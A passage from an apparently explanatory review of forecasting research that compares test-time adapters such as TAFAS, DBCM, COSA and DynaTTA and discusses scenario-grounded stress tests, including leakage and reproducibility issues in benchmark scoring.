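The simplest repair is to choose the forecasting method by the day of the week, which is known in advance. The rule uses Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, because each had the lowest validation error of the untrained options on those days. Over the whole test period, this lowered the MAE from 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone to 20.46. Graph WaveNet still did better, at 18.50, but it needs training on the local data. Choosing by timestamp works only for conditions that can be read from the calendar and have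 occurred before, such as weekends, so it would not help with a sudden bridge closure.

### Adapters that learn from revealed values

TTRA had to adapt without correct answers, like the test-time methods for CLIP. But in forecasting, the true values arrive later, and *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes several methods that learn from them. The first was TAFAS, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*. It adjusts small calibration modules and leaves the forecaster unchanged. If a model forecasts the next 96 hours, a quarter of the true values are known after 24 hours. TAFAS can then use the errors so far to adjust its modules and revise the forecast for the remaining 72 hours.

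Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *DBCM* that forecast errors often follow similar patterns across the series in a dataset. Their adapter therefore learns one main correction for all series and a smaller one for each. Over 144 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon, it lowered the mean squared error by 6.2% on average, compared with 4.1% for TAFAS. For Chronos-2, the reduction ranged from 4% on one set of electricity transformer readings to 42% on another.

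These gains are partly due to how the forecasts are scored. The published errors of the adapted models include their revised forecasts, whereas the unchanged forecaster's predictions are not revised, so some of the advantage may come from having later information.

Another method, COSA, has a more serious problem. According to Jeon, Kang and colleagues, it updates its adapter with the true values of a whole test batch right after scoring that batch, even if some of those values still lie in the future. This is also test data leakage, but it happens during testing rather than pretraining. When the researchers trained their own adapter this way, its average error with the forecaster iTransformer fell from 0.344 to 0.336.

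TTFBench evaluates test-time adapters under stronger shifts. Grover and Etemad introduced it in *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* (2025), together with DynaTTA, an adapter that changes faster when the shift is larger. The benchmark adds artificial trends, seasonal waves, sudden regime changes, and noise of varying strength to the test series. Because it leaves the training and validation data unchanged, researchers know exactly what the shift consists of.

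Grover and Etemad report that DynaTTA consistently improves forecasts on TTFBench and other data. Jeon, Kang and colleagues also report gains for their own adapter on TTFBench, but they couldn't confirm the results for DynaTTA. In their tests on six ordinary datasets, adding DynaTTA to iTransformer raised the average error by 35%. They took DynaTTA's 15 settings from another paper and had trouble reproducing results with the official code, so the settings may be at fault rather than the method.

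The gains on TTFBench are compatible with the failure in San Diego because the successful adapters learned from true values as these arrived, while TTRA had only the inputs. The duration of the shift probably matters too. An added trend or wave continues, so a correction learned from recent errors remains useful, but Saturday traffic lasts one day and returns six days later, when the adapter has adjusted to weekdays again. An adapter that learns from true values might still improve forecasts for the later hours of a Saturday, but the traffic study didn't test one.

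### Stress tests built from scenarios

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) proposes tests that imitate specific kinds of failure, whereas a trend or sine wave added to a test series doesn't correspond to any particular event. One example is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. In a connected sequence, heating demand reached a record, power plants froze, and groups of sensors failed. Adding independent noise to each reading can't reproduce such a sequence. This position paper describes what a benchmark should contain but doesn't test any forecasters.

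In an ordinary benchmark, a test case consists of an input X and the true future values Y. The proposal extends it to

test case = (X̃, Ỹ, Θ, φ, δ), with X̃ = φ(X; Θ) and δ = κ(Θ)

The failure operator φ is a rule that turns an ordinary input X into a stressed one, X̃. Its parameters Θ describe the event in terms that a practitioner would recognize, such as the size of a surge in demand or the number of failed sensors. Ỹ contains the true values under the scenario, and κ converts the parameters into a difficulty score δ. Researchers would then report the error for each setting of Θ instead of one average:

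error(f, Θ) = E[ ℓ(f(X̃), Ỹ) | Θ ]

The proposal mentions a surge in demand combined with missing sensor readings. The following numbers for such a scenario are invented. Electricity demand is normally 100 megawatts every hour. A cold spell raises it in three equal hourly steps, after which it stays at the higher level. The forecast starts when the rise is complete, but the most recent readings may be missing. With a rise of 60%, the last three readings are 120, 140 and 160, and the true value in the next hour is 160. A simple forecaster that repeats the latest available reading has these errors, in megawatts:

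| Rise in demand | All readings available | Last reading missing | Last two readings missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 20 | 40 |

In this example, the cold spell and the missing readings cause an error only when they occur together. A benchmark that tested them separately would miss this failure, and one that reported only the average error of 10 would not show what caused it.

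Zhao, Xu and Xue want benchmarks to cover short events and lasting changes, in single series and in connected ones, with graded levels of difficulty. But δ depends only on the parameters of the scenario, so it could fail in the same way as the Wasserstein-1 distance. A permanent doubling of demand would get a high score if κ rose with the size of the change, although a forecaster that rescales its inputs might handle it easily. Testing whether scenarios with a higher δ are harder, and for which models, would require measuring forecast errors.

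One of the three objections they consider is that larger foundation models will learn to handle crises because their training data will include enough past ones. They reply that future crises will differ from those in the data, and that a correct forecast of a past crisis doesn't show whether the model learned the mechanism or memorized the outcome. The reply is reasonable, given the evidence of leakage in forecasting benchmarks, but their own method doesn't fully avoid memorization. If a scenario changes only the input, as a sensor failure does, the true future values remain those of the original series, and a model may have seen them in pretraining.

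Zhao, Xu and Xue also respond to the possible objection that real disasters make better tests than invented ones. They argue that a test is realistic if it preserves the structure of a failure, whether or not the event took place, and that recorded disasters are too rare to cover each kind of failure. They add that developers of self-driving cars already use generated scenarios in safety tests. These arguments support using artificial scenarios alongside real events, but they don't show that a particular φ preserves the structure of a failure. The paper lists calibration against documented failures as an open problem.

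The last objection is that developers will tune their models to the published parameters. Zhao, Xu and Xue reply that a benchmark can publish its parameters but withhold some combinations for the final test, such as a large surge with many missing sensors. They add that developers can overfit to ordinary benchmarks too, only less visibly. Withholding combinations would prevent developers from tuning to the exact test settings, but they could still train on thousands of storms generated by the same operator. Some augmentation methods raised ImageNet-C scores in a similar way.
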